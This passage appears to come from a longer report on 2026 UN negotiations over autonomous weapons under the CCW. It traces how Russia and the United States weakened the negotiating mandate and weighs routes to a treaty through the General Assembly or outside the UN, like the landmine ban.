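The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Their task was to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed holding 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and finishing a draft of a new CCW protocol that year. Løvold, who writes a newsletter for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, is well informed but not neutral.

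Later in October a Peruvian diplomat, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower version, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. Six days later, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

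Fewer states supported binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the CCW conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. The higher vote in New York probably included governments that would have been content with voluntary rules.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The United States argued for voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and had earlier insisted that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so either country could stop an agreement alone. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave way:

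| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
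| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. The final text gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, and postpones the decision on whether the result will be binding until the drafting is over.

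Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The step is small. Governments may now draft a text, but Russia and the United States can still veto any line, and the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions. The CCW has not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

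Some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for talks elsewhere (Farge 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty by majority vote, as it did with the nuclear test ban in 1996 after the consensus-based Conference on Disarmament failed to agree. That treaty has still not entered into force, because it requires ratification by a list of states that includes the United States. A treaty on autonomous weapons could omit such a condition, but states could still decline to join.

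Governments could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did for antipersonnel landmines. Six nongovernmental organisations began campaigning for a ban in the early 1990s, and willing states signed one in 1997. Russia, China and the United States never joined. The ban still affected some states outside it, and the United States hardly used such mines for three decades, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

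A treaty on autonomous weapons that the main producers did not join would act in the same indirect way. It would strengthen the stigma against the weapons and stop companies in member countries from making them, but American sales of chips like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drones would continue. Members might also leave when they felt threatened. Since 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the landmine treaty so they can defend themselves with mines.
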